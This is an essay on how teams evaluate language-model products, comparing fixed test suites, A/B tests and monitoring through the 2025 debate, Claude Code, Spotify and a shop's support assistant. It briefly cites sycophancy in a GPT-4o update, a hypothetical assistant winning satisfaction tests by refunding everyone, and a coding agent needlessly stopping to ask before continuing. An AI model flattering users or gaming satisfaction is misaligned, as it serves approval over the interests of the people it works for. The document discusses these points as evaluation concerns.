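A fixed test can also penalise a solution that its designers didn't foresee. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but Anthropic reports that the model failed the task as written.

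Lehman and Stanley (2011) took this kind of objection much further in *Abandoning Objectives*. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The standard method bred from the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit in a straight line. Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and bred from networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had, including those in an archive of past attempts.

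In a medium-difficulty maze, novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 attempts to find a solution, while the standard method, which aimed at the exit, needed about 56,000. In a harder maze, where each run allowed 250,000 attempts, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the standard method in only three. The standard method did no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four runs.

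The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit. A robot that enters one gets a high score, and its descendants stay there because they would have to move away from the exit before they could reach it. Product teams can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the shop's engineers redesign the assistant to plan the whole conversation before it acts, and the first version passes 70% of tasks while the old design passes 80%. A team that keeps only changes that raise the score will discard the new design, even if a month's work would have raised it to 95%.

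The maze results don't show that product teams should stop aiming at goals. Straight-line distance was a bad measure for that maze, and a score based on distance along the corridors would have led the robots out of the dead ends. Novelty search also worked because a walled maze has limited places to end up. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside, and both methods almost always failed. The space of possible support assistants is more like the open maze, because an assistant can mishandle a refund in countless new ways. The experimenters also still used the exit to decide when a run had succeeded.

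The idea that a promising new approach may need temporary protection from the score does carry over. The shop could give the redesign six weeks on a separate branch and not require it to beat the old version until the end. It would still have to pass the usual tests before reaching customers.

### The dispute of 2025

In September 2025, people who build products on language models argued publicly about whether they needed evaluation suites. Ben's Bites' *any model in your cli* summarises the main posts. Two participants ran companies with an interest in the answer. Ankur Goyal's company, Braintrust, sells evaluation tools, and Ben Hylak's company, Raindrop, sells monitoring and A/B testing.

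Li and Goyal (2025), in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, advise teams to use evaluations instead of A/B tests wherever they can. They argue that A/B testing made sense when each version of a product was expensive to build, but AI can now produce dozens. Evaluations are much faster for a small product. The shop would need about four months of traffic to compare 20 new prompts with its current one on live customers and detect a two-point difference for each. It could run all of them on its evaluation suite in an afternoon, though luck would inflate the winner's score.

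Hylak replied in Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* that a suite is only a collection of problems the team already knows about. He compares language model products with ordinary software, which companies tested heavily when they shipped it on CD-ROM because a bug could take years to fix. Now that they can fix a bug in minutes, they test the critical parts and monitor the rest. He recommends running around 100 tests to catch known problems, then releasing to a small share of users and watching for signs of trouble.

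The comparison works only when a quick fix undoes the harm, and fixing a prompt doesn't recover refunds sent to the wrong people.

Raindrop also says that A/B tests give answers in hours, but that depends on how many conversations a product has. If a product has a million conversations a day and 1% of them go to a new version, a test can detect a two-point drop from an 80% success rate in about eight hours. With the shop's 1,000 conversations a day, the same test would take more than ten months. Malte Ubl, whom Willison quotes, similarly thought in 2024 that the industry's faith in A/B tests came mostly from growing established consumer products in small steps.

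Other critics objected to what vendors were selling. Hacktrace's *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* dismisses ready-made scores such as "answer relevancy" and "toxicity", and insists that a team has to find the measures that matter for its own product. Husain and Shankar also warn against generic metrics, so Hacktrace is arguing against badly chosen suites. *Stop overbuilding evals* (2025), which draws on 12 years of building search engines, recommends first releasing a change to real users behind a switch that can turn it off, then reading the results, and building numerical tests later.

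### Shankar's defence and the example of Claude Code

Shankar defended evaluation by defining it broadly. As Ben's Bites summarises her post, an expert who regularly uses the product and changes it in response is already evaluating it. By that definition, almost nobody works without evaluation. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* accepts this but argues that the definition avoids the useful question of whether a team should write its tests down.

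According to LangWatch, the sceptics' main example was Claude Code, a very successful product that supposedly had no evaluation suite. Anthropic's account partly supports the sceptics. The Claude Code team began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, and added evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, then for broader faults such as over-engineering.

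By July 2026 the team was using both methods heavily. According to Wu, new features go to Anthropic's employees first, and the team releases a feature publicly only if enough employees use it and keep using it. This can reveal demand that nobody predicted and that no test suite would have shown. Wu saw little need for a feature that lets people control a session on their laptop from a phone, but after its release many users told her they relied on it every night.

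The team also has a suite of external evaluations and a larger internal suite. When users complain about the agent's habits, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping to ask whether to continue, the team ranks the complaints and writes tests for the worst ones. If a faulty change gets past the automated code reviewer and causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's test set. Wu says the team still isn't completely confident that a prompt change is an improvement.

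Claude Code is therefore good evidence that a team can start without a suite, but not that it can keep working that way. It is also unusually well suited to learning from daily use, because the engineers who build a coding agent are typical of its users. The shop's engineers, by contrast, could use their assistant every day without ever needing a refund for a broken kettle, so their use might not show how well it handles such requests.

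Advocates of monitoring now see a clear role for tests too. Raindrop had supported its case by quoting Replit's founding engineer, who wrote that a suite will always lag behind what users do. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), by 2026 Replit had built ViBench, a public benchmark that checks whether generated apps work, and used offline tests together with results from live use. *Designing Agents* (Hylak, 2026) recommends testing the whole system as well as tracking problems in live use.

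Steve's Blog offers a plausible explanation for the backlash. Most serious AI products now have an evaluation suite, but many of those suites have never caught a fault or changed a decision. A score might go from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what to do about it. A team with such a suite loses little by deleting it, and may wrongly conclude that evaluation doesn't work.

### What live experiments add

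Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the release of a successful change. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or the length of listening sessions, got worse. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

These figures probably cover many ordinary features as well as language model products. Some of the rollbacks must also be false alarms, because a team that watches many measures will see some drop by chance. Still, the results are strong evidence that a good offline score isn't enough to show that a change helps.

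Spotify uses both in sequence. An offline suite checks whether a change does what its designers intended, and an A/B test then checks whether that intention was worth pursuing. Suppose the shop has 100 ideas, 12 of which would succeed with customers. If its suite rejects half of the bad ideas and a tenth of the good ones, about 55 reach an A/B test, and about 20% of those succeed. The team runs about 45% fewer experiments and loses about one good idea.

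Spotify also recommends running model-based graders on the data from the A/B tests. If the graders prefer version A but customers do better with version B, the team knows the suite is rewarding the wrong thing. A team that never experiments on users could optimise for that suite for years without learning of the problem.

### What improvement without fixed tests loses

A team that only compares each version with the last can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each of the shop's releases makes the assistant half a percentage point worse. An A/B test would need about 200,000 conversations, or 200 days of traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. After 20 releases, the success rate has fallen from 80% to 70% without any single comparison showing a problem.

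With a fixed suite of 200 tasks, the team can compare the current version with one from a year ago. If the new version fails 26 tasks that the old one passed and passes only six that the old one failed, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 comparisons. Customer complaints can't provide this comparison, because the customers and their problems have also changed.

People also forget why a rule exists. An engineer may then delete the rule as clutter, as with the insurer's logging instruction described earlier, and only a saved test will catch the mistake.

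Using users' reactions to guide development carries a further risk, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. Customers would probably be happier with an assistant that refunds everyone who asks. It could win an A/B test on satisfaction and repeat purchases while giving away more money than those purchases bring in. This is another reason for the suite to include refund requests that the assistant should refuse.

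### A mixed arrangement

O'Reilly describes improvement as a flywheel in which live use reveals new failures, the team turns the important ones into tests, and the tests guide the next change. In this scheme, a team creates a measure when it discovers a problem, keeps it as a regression check once the product handles that problem, and eventually runs it less often or retires it. O'Reilly warns that a set of measures that never changes is a sign of stagnation.

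For the shop, such an arrangement could have four parts:

| Part | What it contains | Who may read the tasks | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression floor | Tasks the assistant passes reliably | Everyone | After each serious incident or change of policy |
| Capability suite | 200 tasks it often fails | Everyone | After three months, or sooner if it fills up |
| Held-out set | 200 tasks chosen at random from the same collection | Only the person who runs them | Together with the capability suite |
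| Reading real use | Recent conversations | The refund expert and the engineers | Every week |

The floor records what the product must still be able to do. A new version must pass it before release, whatever else has improved. A task that always passes is still worth running if the team would stop a release if it failed, so O'Reilly's advice to retire such measures needs some care here.

The capability suite gives the team a definite target. It needs a time limit because every round of tuning makes the score less trustworthy, even if the score stays far below 100%. The team should write the retirement rule when it builds the suite. The shop could retire the suite after three months, or as soon as two successive releases give different results on five tasks or fewer, since no split of five tasks can be statistically significant.

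When the term ends, the team moves to the floor any tasks that the assistant now reliably passes. Tasks it still fails go into the next suite after someone has checked that they are fair. Because these tasks appear in both suites, they help link the old scores to the new ones. If the score hasn't moved in three months, the team should look for broken graders before concluding that the tasks are too hard.

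The held-out set shows how much of the progress is real. Suppose the score on the capability suite rises from 60% to 80%, with 44 tasks newly passed and four newly failed. On the held-out set, it rises from 60% to 72%, with 34 newly passed and ten newly failed. The best estimate is that 12 points of the gain carry over to new tasks of the same kind, and the other eight come from tuning or luck. That eight-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which suggests but does not prove that the capability suite overstates the progress. The team should run the held-out set only a few times each term and see only the total score. After the term, the engineers can read the tasks and use them for development, and someone has to collect new ones.

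Tests cover only known problems, so people also have to keep reading real conversations. *AI Evals* recommends reading 10 to 20 a week between larger reviews, with a focus on unusual ones. If the shop also reads 20 random conversations each week, a failure that affects 3% of customers has a 46% chance of appearing in the first week's sample and a 91% chance of appearing within four weeks.

### What the arrangement doesn't solve

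The regression floor can hold back a better design. If a test requires the assistant to look up the order before it greets the customer, a new version that greets first will fail even if customers prefer it. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces instead of the path it takes, which removes many of these conflicts. But some are real disagreements about what the product should do, and a person has to settle them, which takes longer when the floor is large.

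Managers can game a retirement rule as easily as a score. A team with disappointing results could declare its suite out of date and start again with easier tasks. It helps to set the retirement date in advance, carry the failed tasks forward into the new suite, publish the final score, and have the retirement approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the new score. But Deming's concern still applies, because people who fear the consequences of a bad number will find another way to improve it.

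The arrangement also doesn't define a good result. The refund expert's standards may shift, and what customers want may conflict with their own interests or the shop's. Held-out tasks don't help, because the same graders score them as the other tasks. An A/B test helps only if it measures an outcome that matters, such as whether the problem stayed solved a month later, and such results are slow to arrive.

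There is also little direct evidence that teams with all four parts build better products. The case for combining them is based on the known faults of each method, the experience of a few companies, and advice from people who often sell tools or courses. Spotify's figures show that offline tests miss a lot, but they don't show how much worse its experiments would have gone without those tests.

A small team may not be able to do everything at once. Boykis (2025), in *Walking around the app*, considers daily checks of live output the minimum for any serious product built on a language model, and offline tests a luxury for teams with enough engineers and good tools. That order makes sense for low-risk products, because reading live output takes little effort and shows which tests are worth writing. The shop should still write a few tests before launch, since its assistant can send money to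 the wrong person on the first day.
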